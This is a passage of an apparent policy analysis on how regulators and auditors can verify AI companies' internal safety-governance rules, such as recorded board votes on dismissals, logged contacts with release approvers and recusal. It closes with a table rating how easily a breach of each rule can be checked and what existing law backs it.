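A rule on independence is much easier to check if it requires a document or a vote than if it forbids a conversation, which usually leaves no record. Companies would make a regulator's or auditor's job easier by favoring rules that leave a record.

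Protection from dismissal, for example, is easier for an outsider to check if the rule requires a recorded vote by a board committee, because the outsider only has to ask for the record. If the company instead promises to dismiss the head of safety only for misconduct, the outsider has to find out what happened, as in the dispute over OpenAI's three researchers.

The ban on private contact is central to separation of functions, but it is the hardest to check. The 1976 rule on private communications partly addresses this problem for federal agencies' contacts with outsiders by requiring officials to put any improper message they receive on the public record. A company could similarly require approvers to log every private conversation about a pending release. An approver might leave one out, but a single email revealing the unlogged conversation would then be enough to prove a breach.

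If staff can appeal to the board but nobody does, it is unclear whether they agree with every decision or are afraid to object. An auditor could compare the number of appeals with the number of written objections, and ask staff in confidence why they did not appeal.

The ratings in the table assume the outsider is a regulator or auditor who can demand records. The public could check very little of this unless the company published it.

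| Rule | How easy a breach is to verify | What to look for | Nearest legal backing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for each release | Easy | A missing document, or one dated after the launch | The EU code's reports to the AI Office |
| Protection from dismissal, with a board vote | Easy | A departure without a recorded vote | SB 53's ban on retaliation, which requires no vote |
| Separate reporting line | Fairly easy | Who signs appraisals and sets pay and budgets | The EU code's separate executive |
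| Appeal to the board | Moderate | Objections that never reached the directors | The OpenAI committee's power to halt releases, which gives staff no right of appeal |
| Recusal of people who built the safeguard | Moderate with a log of who worked on it, hard without one | The same name in the design records and the release vote | None found in the state laws, the EU code or OpenAI's agreement with California |
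| No private contact with the approver | Hard | Messages, calendar entries and accounts from colleagues | None found in the same texts |
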